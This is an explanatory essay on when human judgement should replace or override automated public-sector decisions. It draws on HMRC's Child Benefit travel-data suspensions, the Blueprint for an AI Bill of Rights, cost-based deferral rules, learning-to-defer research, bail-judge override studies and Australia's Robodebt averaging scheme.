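# When human alternatives should override automated decisions: poor data, inadequate infrastructure and social risk

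## What it means to put a person in place of an automated decision

Governments, employers, lenders, schools and hospitals use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan, a school place or a treatment. When a person should make the decision instead, or have the power to overrule it, depends on what that person is there to do. A caseworker who decides a claim from scratch offers a claimant something very different from a call-centre worker who can only repeat what a screen shows.

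In autumn 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped paying Child Benefit to a Belfast mother, called Maria in The Detail's article *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. She had flown from Belfast to Italy for a short break and come home through Dublin. Nobody checks passports on the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, had a record of her departure but not of her return. HMRC sent her a 12-page form and demanded hospital records, letters from her child's school and three months of bank statements.

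By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries like hers and suspended each payment as soon as it opened the enquiry, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). It later confirmed 59% of the claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from these claimants between August 2025 and February 2026, and what its staff could do for them changed during that time.

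### Automated and consequential decisions

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or in practice makes because people normally follow its output. A decision is consequential if it materially affects someone's income, work, housing, education, health, liberty or access to essential services. Stopping a family's Child Benefit without warning is an example.

Whether the suspensions were automated is disputed. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments manually, following guidance, and interpreted claimants' evidence before making final decisions. This argument is persuasive for the final decisions but weaker for the suspensions. HMRC received 40,537 matches for the first rollout. Early checks removed 2,077 of them, for reasons such as the claimant's death or an existing enquiry, and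 staff suspended payment in all 23,794 cases they then opened. A member of staff acted each time, but the match had already determined what that person would do. The suspensions therefore fit the definition of an automated decision, but rulings on claimants' evidence do not.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, uses a narrower definition. Under the law that it explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), special rules cover a decision only if it has legal or similarly significant effects and no "meaningful human involvement". The regulator also leaves out software that applies a simple rule which a person has already set, such as a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. (This guidance is a draft of 31 March 2026. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) the regulator put it out for consultation and said that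 it would inform a statutory code.)

The exclusion for simple rules is sensible for payment cards but risky for benefits. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how programmers can mistranslate a written policy into code or fill its gaps with their own choices. Software that only executes a written rule can still refuse people what the rule gives them, so the wider definition should include it.

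### Five arrangements

People can enter the process at five points, and the point of entry largely determines which errors they are able to correct.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | Errors the person can catch | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alternative: a person makes the decision from the start | Before the system has produced any output | Facts for which the online form has no field; trouble in using the system at all | The official's own mistakes; bad records, if the official relies on the same database |
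| Human decision with a system's advice | After the output, before anyone applies it | Outputs that clash with other evidence in the file | Facts missing from the file; errors that the person has no time to look for |
| Human review | After the decision | Errors that someone notices, contests and can document | Errors that nobody contests, including those in the person's favour; harm suffered in the meantime |
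| Fallback: a manual process takes over | While the system is down or out of reach | Failures that are visible as failures | Wrong outputs from a system that is running normally |
| Withdrawal: the institution ends or suspends use of the system for a class of cases | Once a pattern of error has come to light | Errors that repeat across a group, even among people who never complain | Errors made before the pattern emerged; mistakes in whatever process replaces the system |

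HMRC's payroll check is close to a natural experiment on the timing of human review. In a 2024 pilot, before anyone contacted a claimant, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. The check removed 13% of the matches that HMRC investigated. For the 2025 rollout HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them to carry out first, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. When it brought back a simpler version in late October, it reinstated 5,327 payments, 22% of the total, to people who had already lost them. Staff used the same kind of record both times, but in the rollout they used it to repair decisions rather than to make them with a system's advice. Neither version helped the self-employed, whom payroll records do not cover.

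A human alternative would have given Maria an official who could ask how she had travelled home. That official would have needed to ask, because a person relying only on the Home Office record would reach the same wrong conclusion as a computer. In material for its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a policy paper on automated systems, the White House pointed out that US benefit agencies have generally kept paper and telephone options alongside online ones. It also described an unemployment system in Colorado that shut many people out because it required applicants to prove their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human option. Trained helpers who guide people through an online application, such as the "navigators" for American health insurance, are useful but are not a human alternative, because they do not decide the application.

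Fallback would not have helped her, because HMRC's data match ran as designed, on records that the Home Office had warned were no proof of residence. In the White House's example of fallback, a building manager opens the door when the card reader breaks, and everyone can see that it has broken.

Institutions often combine these arrangements. One common combination is deferral, a rule by which the system passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. The person decides freely, but only in those cases.

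### Overriding one case and withdrawing a system

An override is a human decision that prevails over the system's output in a particular case, while a withdrawal covers a whole class of cases. From late October HMRC staff could accept a claimant's word over the telephone and restore the payment, which was an override. At the end of that month HMRC also stopped opening new enquiries, which was a temporary withdrawal. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it at first left out Northern Ireland residents, wherever they had travelled. In April it brought back those who had travelled anywhere except Ireland, because they were found to be ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK. A trip to Italy like Maria's could therefore lead to an enquiry again, although HMRC now gave claimants at least a month to send evidence before it suspended a payment.

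Withdrawing an automated system, unlike overriding one of its decisions, gives up its correct decisions along with its wrong ones. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, and more than a third of the people it investigated were not entitled to the money. That explains why it repaired the scheme instead of abandoning it. HMRC has since told Parliament that the scheme is back in normal operation and that it expects savings below its original estimate of £350 million.

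A court can force a withdrawal when an agency will not choose one. In *Chianne D. v. Harris* (2026), heard in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the plaintiffs represented everyone Florida had cut off from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after finding their income too high and sending a notice that gave neither the income figure nor the limit. Each of them could in principle ask for a hearing, which might end in an override. The judge went further and ordered the state to stop all income-based terminations until its notices contained the household size and income behind the decision, the Tampa Bay Times reported in *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026).

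Her reason was the quality of the notices, and she did not order Florida to reinstate people. The order still covered people whom hearings could not help because they did not know what income the state had counted and so could not tell that it was wrong. Telephone help was no substitute, because she found that callers to the state's call center could face blocked lines, long waits or wrong information (WUSF, 2026). Oregon had taken a similar step in 2023 without a ruling against it. Its health authority restored benefits and paused closures for people over the income or resource limits until it could improve its notices.

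### Hard cases

When a benefits clerk reads a refusal aloud from the screen without assessing the claim, the decision is still automated, even though the claimant has met a person. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office asks whether someone with authority, discretion and competence can really influence the decision before it takes effect, or merely applies the system's outcome, as this clerk does.

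A reviewer who sees only a score may find it surprising, but she has nothing to compare it with. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined recruitment software, it often found a less obvious version of this problem, in which managers could open every candidate's answers but probably did not. Most of the employers had described their tools as decision support. In the ICO's case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager has been trained to review them all. He looks at the greens first, then glances at the reds and rejects them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though he clicked the button, while a candidate he properly assesses gets a human decision with the same software. The case study implies that whether a decision is automated has to be judged case by case, and the ICO's draft guidance accordingly treats occasional spot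 checks as insufficient.

A telephone agent who agrees that the system is wrong but has no power to change the result provides information, and perhaps sympathy, but not human review. The Information Commissioner's Office, in an older post, quoted European guidance that a reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". HMRC's telephone staff had that power once HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office thought this change had probably lowered the standard of evidence, making decisions less accurate. Formal authority may not be enough. The White House cited a patient who went without pain relief because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

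The last hard case is an official who applies a fixed rule with pen and paper, such as refusing any claim from someone whose income is above a limit. The decision is not automated, but the claimant may get none of what she hoped a person would bring, because the official has no more discretion than a program would. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor who visited a disabled person to fill in a form for a system that allocated home care. One field was for foot problems. The assessor entered none because the person was an amputee, a relevant fact that the assessor could see but the form had no place for.

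The same chapter separates rules that officials write from rules that a computer derives from past data, and notes that people can apply the derived rules by hand. Suppose a lending clerk adds up points on a scorecard that a computer derived from old repayment records. If she normally follows the total, the computer-derived rule determines the decision even though she does the arithmetic.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

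The Executive Office of the President's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is an influential statement of what people should be able to expect from automated systems. Its five principles apply to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including systems that only aid a decision. The commentary *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* ranks it as the most influential of the Biden administration's AI guidance documents and credits it with a profound effect on state and local laws, though this is one commentator's opinion.

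The last of the five principles concerns human involvement, and the White House made three separate demands in it:

- People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, "where appropriate". They should receive brief, clear notice of that option and suffer no disadvantage for using it.
- People should have timely human consideration and a remedy, through a "fallback and escalation process", if the system fails, produces an error or gives a result that they want to contest. The drafters thus put cover during an outage and review after a decision under one heading.
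- In sensitive fields such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, a person should consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect. The White House was content for a system to provide information or a favourable outcome directly. It did not want one to intervene in sentencing or medical care without human consideration.

The Executive Office of the President covered withdrawing a system from use under a different principle, on safety and effectiveness, and listed it as one possible result of testing and monitoring.

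The White House also set tests for the human part of the process. It should be proportionate, with more staff and closer oversight where the automated system has more power over outcomes. It should also be accessible, and agencies should test it on people who have trouble with the automated system, since they are the most likely to need it. *Holmes v. Knodell*, a case about food aid in Missouri, shows a failure of accessibility. *New Technologies, Old Rights*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, recounts that Ms Holmes rang at least thirteen times for an interview the state required, and that the state then refused her application because she had not completed one. The US District Court for the Western District of Missouri found that callers in July 2023 waited more than fifty minutes on average.

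How quickly human help must be available depends on the system. Where software can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, the White House wanted help to be available at once or, where possible, before the harm. To be effective, a reviewer's new decision has to reach every part of the automated system, undo the consequences of the old one and keep the same error from recurring. The agency should maintain the human route for as long as it uses the system. The White House also wanted that route to be convenient and equitable, and asked for training against automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

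HMRC did not have to follow an American policy paper, but the paper's tests are a fair way to assess its scheme. The first rollout failed on timeliness because HMRC stopped payments before asking claimants any questions. Its effectiveness is hard to judge because HMRC could not tell its auditors how long it had taken on average to restore a payment. The White House wanted agencies to publish average and maximum waiting times for human consideration.

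The Blueprint was never binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which wrote it, described it in a legal disclaimer as a white paper that did not constitute US government policy and created no enforceable rights. The text is now on an archive site under a banner that marks it as historical material. Anyone who wants to insist on a human decision has to rely on binding laws, which differ in what they require.

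The Blueprint's qualifier "where appropriate" also leaves open the central question of when a person should decide. The White House tied appropriateness to "reasonable expectations in a given context", with a focus on broad access and on protection from especially harmful impacts. Expectations are an unreliable guide, because if an agency closes its counters and telephone lines, claimants will eventually stop expecting to reach a person, and the agency's duty to provide one would shrink. The criteria for when a person's judgement is worth the extra cost and delay must therefore come from the decision itself. The main candidates are poor data about the person, inadequate infrastructure for the system, and social risks (harms that reach beyond one mistaken decision) that the people affected do not understand.

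## When handing a case to a person reduces harm

Handing a case to a person reduces harm if that person is likely to decide better than the system would, and by enough to justify the extra time and expense. In a benefits office, this can vary from claim to claim, even when the same caseworker and software are available.

### The cost rule

Take a group of similar cases. Let *m* be the share that the machine would get wrong, *h* the share that a person would get wrong, *L* the cost of one error and *c* the cost of human handling per case. Leaving a case to the machine costs *mL* on average. Giving it to a person costs *hL* + *c*, since the institution pays for the handling whether the decision turns out right or wrong. The person is the better choice when *hL* + *c* is less than *mL*, which is the same as:

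(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

*L* and *c* have to include everyone's losses. An agency that counts only its own money will set *L* too low, because most of the harm of a wrongful denial falls on the claimant. It may also leave claimants' waiting time out of *c*.

People often treat high stakes as a sufficient reason for a human decision. Under this rule they are not, because *L* multiplies the difference between the two error rates. If the person is more accurate than the machine, higher stakes strengthen the case for a handover. If the person is less accurate, they strengthen the case against it. (Some reasons for wanting a person have nothing to do with accuracy, and this calculation leaves them out.)

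### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 10,000 benefit renewals to decide. The figures here are invented. The machine errs in 2% of the 9,000 cases with complete records and in 22% of the 1,000 with incomplete records. A caseworker errs in 8% of cases, whether or not the records are complete. Each error costs 50 units, and each case handled by a person costs 2.

| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of handling | Total |
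|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 400 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Caseworkers decide everything | 800 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Caseworkers decide only the incomplete records | 260 | 13,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| The same split, but caseworkers see only the incomplete record | 400 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |

Sending every case to a caseworker costs three times as much as leaving every case to the machine. Even if the caseworkers were unpaid, the total would be 40,000 units, because they make four times as many mistakes as the machine on complete records. Sending them only the incomplete records saves 5,000 units compared with using the machine alone. On each of those cases, the caseworker's lower error rate saves an average of 0.14 × 50 = 7 units, and the agency pays 2 units for the caseworker.

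The last row assumes that the caseworker has only the same faulty record as the machine, and so also errs 22% of the time. The agency is then 2,000 units worse off than if it had left the cases to the machine. Handing them over leaves the agency better off only if the caseworker's error rate is below 18%, and to get there she probably needs a source of facts that the machine lacks, such as a telephone call to the claimant. The agency can afford the call, because human handling could cost up to 7 units per case before the machine became cheaper again.

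The example also assumes that the agency can tell which records are incomplete. If a complete record goes to a caseworker by mistake, the agency loses 5 units, which is 3 from the caseworker's higher error rate plus 2 for handling. A correct referral gains the same amount, so with these figures a warning flag has to be right more than half the time to be worth having.

### From Chow's reject rule to learning to defer

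Engineers studied a version of this problem long before benefit agencies faced it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. The system finds the most probable answer and rejects the item if that probability is below a threshold that depends on the cost of a rejection relative to an error. In the worked example, passing a case to a caseworker costs 6 units on average (4 for her expected errors and 2 for handling) and an error costs 50, so the machine should reject any case in which its chance of error exceeds 6/50, or 12%. This gives the same split as the cost rule, with the incomplete records above 12% and the complete ones below it.

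Chow's rule gives the best result only if the system's probabilities are correct. It also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, as though the person who receives the cases were equally good at all of them. But a caseworker may be excellent with the accounts of self-employed claimants and poor with foreign documents, and a system with low confidence in both kinds of case will send her both.

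Madras and colleagues addressed this second weakness in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced "learning to defer". They trained the system with information about the decision-maker who would receive its cases, so that it could learn to pass on the ones that person handles better. In tests with three types of decision-maker, learning to defer was more accurate than ordinary rejection at every rate of deferral, and the best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and the machine working alone.

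Mozannar and Sontag gave this method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their system combines a classifier that decides cases with a "rejector" that chooses which ones to hand to the expert, and it needs only samples of the expert's past decisions. A computer cannot easily minimise a plain count of mistakes, because the count jumps as the system's settings change, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag found one that is consistent, meaning that with enough data the best solution for the substitute is also the best for the original problem.

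This literature uses almost the same cost rule. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of a deferral as α times the expert's error plus a constant β. Its worked example sets α = 1 and β = 0.04. If a machine error counts as 1, a caseworker must therefore be at least four percentage points more accurate than the machine to justify handing her the case.

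Recent work has relaxed some of the practical requirements. An agency that has bought a finished system may be unable to retrain it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a deferral step that can be added afterwards and proves that, under stated conditions, this step is equivalent to Chow's rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) deals with choosing among several experts. Someone still has to find out how good the experts are, which is expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that earlier methods generally assume this information is already available, and proposes limiting how often the system consults an expert during training.

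Staff also change. HMRC, for example, switched from experienced to temporary staff after its pilot, so an error rate measured in the pilot would have misled anyone planning the rollout. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists several attempts to defer to experts who were not included in the system's training, or in conditions that shift over time. These methods help route cases well once the error rates can be estimated, but they cannot make the caseworker better informed.

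Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, scores the risk of a decision as its severity multiplied by the system's lack of confidence. If the system is 95% confident, the risk is 0.005 for a decision of severity 0.1 and 0.05 for one of severity 1. Keeping confidence and severity separate is sensible, but Sarker's policy escalates any case above a maximum risk without requiring the reviewer to be more accurate than the system. A severe case could therefore go to someone who is more likely than the system to get it wrong. Sarker tested the framework only on simulated decisions.

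### The case for leaving the decision to the machine

The worked example gave the caseworker an advantage on the incomplete records. Psychologists have spent decades looking for such advantages and have found few. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies comparing expert judgement with a formula or other fixed procedure across a wide range of predictions. The fixed procedure almost always matched or beat the expert.

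*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies of human health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half they had no substantial lead. Even so, the cost rule favours a formula that is only as accurate as a person, because it is cheaper to run.

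Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire that treats human judgement as a risky new technology, cites pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsy twice. Their two ratings had a correlation of 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1.

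However, Grove and Meehl compared two ways of combining a given set of data, which could include an interviewer's ratings or a person's life history. Their result has little bearing on who should collect the facts. It applies fully to the caseworker in the last row of the table, who reinterprets the same record the machine used, but much less to one who phones the claimant and learns something new. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly allows that judges may need a power to override when the data contain errors or the case has unusual facts. Even so, the evidence gives the agency a reason to enter what the caseworker learns into the record and let the formula decide, if the formula can take it into account.

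Bail is the best-known test of the argument for consequential decisions. An American judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used machine learning to rank defendants by risk and compared the ranking with judges' decisions. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants ranked riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again.

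The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on some judges being stricter than others. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would jail, and their later conduct shows which of them were dangerous. The strict judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing the next riskiest defendants. If they had chosen them in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing about half as many people.

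*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who could reject an algorithm's advice, a points-based recommendation to release or detain a defendant. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, rejecting 12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention.

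A judge may override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, which does not make her a worse predictor. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had been jailed, so no one knew how they would have behaved if released. Because cases reached the judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes by extrapolating from strict judges to lenient ones.

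The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Under the cost rule, *m* − *h* was negative for most judges in the cases they chose to override.

### What the better judges knew

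The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime.

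A court could not easily identify the better judges in advance. They resembled the others in age, politics and experience, except that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on judges and algorithms, also cautions that 62 judges is a small sample for drawing conclusions about who does well. The main finding has held up in review, and Angelova and colleagues repeated the 90% figure in their 2025 article in the Review of Economic Studies.

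The study's relevance to a benefits caseworker is less certain. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The report contained facts that the score ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but most of the judges used this extra information badly. The caseworker in the example is useful because they find out what is missing, which the judges did not do. The study is strong evidence against letting officials override a score after only reading a file, but weak evidence against letting them do so after making enquiries.

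*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier experiments that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) finds that a risk score meant to reduce detention in Kentucky did not increase releases overall, and that it widened racial disparities because judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

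Advice can also change a decision without improving anyone's prediction. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her explanation is that judges would bear less of the blame for a released defendant's offence if they had followed a recommendation. If so, judges who decided without one were acting partly on fear of blame. An agency should therefore expect its caseworkers' measured error rates to change when it changes who is held responsible for mistakes. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, developed methods for measuring such effects by experiment and applied them to early data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk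 score.

### Letting machines approve but only people refuse

The calculation so far has treated all errors as equally harmful, but in benefits the two kinds of error are very different. A wrongful denial can leave a family unable to pay rent, while a wrongful payment costs the public money that it may be able to absorb. One response is to let the machine approve claims but require a person to make every refusal. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights took a similar approach to high-risk decisions when it accepted that a system might provide a favourable outcome directly.

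Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is entitled to payment. Let *D* be the loss from a wrongful denial and *F* the loss from a wrongful payment. Automatic refusal then has an expected loss of *pD*, and automatic approval has one of (1 − *p*)*F*. A caseworker who errs 8% of the time in either direction, and whose review costs 2 units, has an expected loss of 0.08 × [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*] + 2. The agency should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Which option that is depends heavily on *D* and *F*.

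| Wrongful denial costs | Wrongful payment costs | Machine refuses if the chance of entitlement is below | Machine approves if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 12% | 88% |
| 200 | 50 | 3% | 71% |
| 200 | 150 | 7% | 88% |

When a wrongful denial becomes four times as harmful, the machine should refuse far fewer claims. It should also approve more, because a caseworker will sometimes wrongly refuse a claim, and those mistakes have become more harmful too. If the machine's most reliable refusals are wrong 2% of the time, a complete ban on automatic refusal is justified only when a wrongful denial does at least about 322 units of harm, more than six times as much as a wrongful payment. An agency might still prefer a complete ban at a lower ratio if it doubts that its software can tell a 2% chance of entitlement from a 10% chance.

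The calculation assumes *p* is fixed, but fraud can change it. Once applicants learn which answers lead to automatic approval, dishonest ones will give those answers, and the share of approved claimants who are entitled will fall. The same false answers may also work many times before anyone notices. The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of approvals. In the worked example, checking 200 of the 9,000 complete renewals would cost only 400 units. Automatic approval is harder to defend where there is already evidence of fraud. With the costs in the middle row of the table, the 59% eligibility rate in HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries is too low for automatic approval and far too high for automatic refusal, so a person should decide before the payment stops.

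Overpayments can also harm claimants. If the agency later demands its money back, a claimant who has already spent it is left with a debt. The bottom row of the table accounts for this by raising the cost of a wrongful payment to 150, and the software then needs to be 88% sure before it approves a claim. A demand for repayment is also an adverse decision. If software issues it, the software has in effect refused the claim, months late and after the money has been spent. An agency that reserves refusals for people therefore has to reserve repayment demands for them too. Automatic approval would be much safer if the agency also wrote off overpayments that were its own fault.

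The policy suits benefits better than jobs or school places. If 300 people apply for 100 places, each approval leaves one fewer place for everyone else, so a machine that only approves applicants still ends up refusing 200 people.

Requiring a person to make refusals also gives that power to people who may use it too readily. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that nobody can observe the mistake when a lender turns down someone who would have repaid, or a judge detains someone who would have come to court. A bad loan or a missed court date is visible, so decision-makers have a reason to be harsh. In the bail cases that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode recommendations to release in roughly one case in ten. Making the algorithm's release recommendations final would have freed those defendants, and would also have removed the discretion that Kentucky's judges used unequally.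 The requirement achieves little if the official merely confirms the system's recommendation.

### Unknown error rates

All these calculations need error rates, and institutions often lack them for the cases in which a handover matters most. A supplier's figures may not help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers usually build a system for a different population or setting from the one in which an agency uses it. One of their examples is a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Liu, Raji and colleagues add that accurate predictions do not guarantee better outcomes, because outcomes depend on what staff do with the predictions.

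Unobserved outcomes, such as how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, are a harder problem. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of their judges did worse than the algorithm, partly by extrapolating from strict judges to lenient ones. They calculated that without this extrapolation the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, based on the extreme assumptions that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly. The 90% figure therefore depends on a statistical method as well as on the court's records, although several variations of the method gave similar results.

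Benefit agencies can check their decisions more easily than courts or lenders can. A lender cannot observe whether a borrower it refused would have repaid, but an investigator can establish whether a claimant lived in the country last spring. An agency could take two random samples of incomplete renewals, have the automated system decide one and caseworkers the other, and investigate every case in both. If the true error rates were those in the worked example, samples of 200 would typically put the caseworkers' advantage between about 7 and 21 percentage points, above the 4 needed to justify the handover. Samples of 50 would give a range of about 0 to 28, too wide to show whether the advantage exceeds 4.

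Even a careful trial of this kind covers only the records that the agency already knows to be incomplete. A wrong entry is harder to detect than a missing field because it looks just like a right one. The machine's confidence score will be just as high as for any other entry, so neither Chow's threshold nor a rule based on completeness will send the case to a person.

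## Poor data

Data are poor for a decision if an official who applied the rules to them correctly would still reach the wrong result. The same data may be good enough for another purpose. A record of a year's earnings is enough for an annual tax bill, but it cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Australia's government used annual records to estimate fortnightly earnings and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

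### Five defects and how to find them

Missing data can do harm when software treats the gap as a fact. Software may read a blank income field as an income of zero or, as in HMRC's Child Benefit checks, treat a missing record of a return flight as evidence that someone lives abroad. Before switching on a system, an agency can count the blanks and zeros in each field and compare them with the counts in a source it trusts. If one field suddenly has far more zeros than before, a database query has probably failed.

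Records that were once accurate can become out of date. An agency may refuse a claimant who has lost her job because the database still shows her salary. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?* (2024) criticises the system Jordan uses to rank aid applicants partly because it relies on a static view of people's circumstances. An agency can compare the age of each entry with how fast that kind of fact changes, since a record of earnings can be wrong within weeks but a date of birth stays the same.

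A correct entry can also be matched to the wrong person. Agencies that combine databases without a shared identity number have to match people by details such as name and address, and many people share a name. Even a low rate of false matches can account for a large share of refusals. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 10,000 people apply for food aid that excludes car owners, that 200 of them own a car, and that the software attaches a stranger's car to 1% of the rest. It will flag 298 applicants as car owners, and 98 of them, about a third, will have no car. Before refusing anybody, the agency can estimate the share of false matches by checking a random sample of matches against a second source, such as a home visit.

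A proxy is a measurable substitute for what an agency wants to know, such as car ownership for wealth. A decision based on a proxy can be wrong even when every entry is accurate, so checking the entries will not reveal the error. Instead, the agency has to visit a sample of households, measure their living standards directly and count how many of the poorest the proxy would exclude.

Finally, a model may be built on data from a different population than the one it is used on. For example, a credit model built on data from people with steady salaries may misjudge seasonal workers. The remedy is to test the model on local cases before it affects anyone. The test results should show errors separately for each group, since a good average can hide poor results for a small group.

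All these checks measure how common a defect is but rarely identify whose records have it, which limits what an agency can safely decide from a record alone.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefit going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefit depended on a person's income in each fortnight. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the department took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported at the time.

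A woman might earn A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. For the other 13, she is out of work, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the year, her earnings appear as A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
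|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 (no claim) | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$75 | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

The department would claim back 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, from a woman who owes nothing.

The calculation would have been right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Under the simplified rule, it would also give the right total for a claimant whose pay moved between A$400 and A$800, because each extra dollar reduces her benefit by the same 50 cents. It fails for people whose pay sometimes falls so low that they lose no benefit, or rises so high that they receive none. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of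 income averaging lacked basic common sense* that stable earnings are unlikely among people without standard full-time hours and students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The department could have found the fault by testing the method on old cases in which it already knew the fortnightly pay.

When the two figures differed, the department asked claimants to explain. It did not have their fortnightly earnings and left them to find the data, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. If they did not send enough information, the department treated this as proof that they owed money and recorded a debt, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

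Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. According to the inquiry, as quoted in the judgment, lawyers at the Department of Social Services stressed in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, and policy staff warned that a debt calculated from averaged income might be wrong. A minute to ministers in February 2015 noted that the change would need legislation. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned any legal risk and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the whole budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

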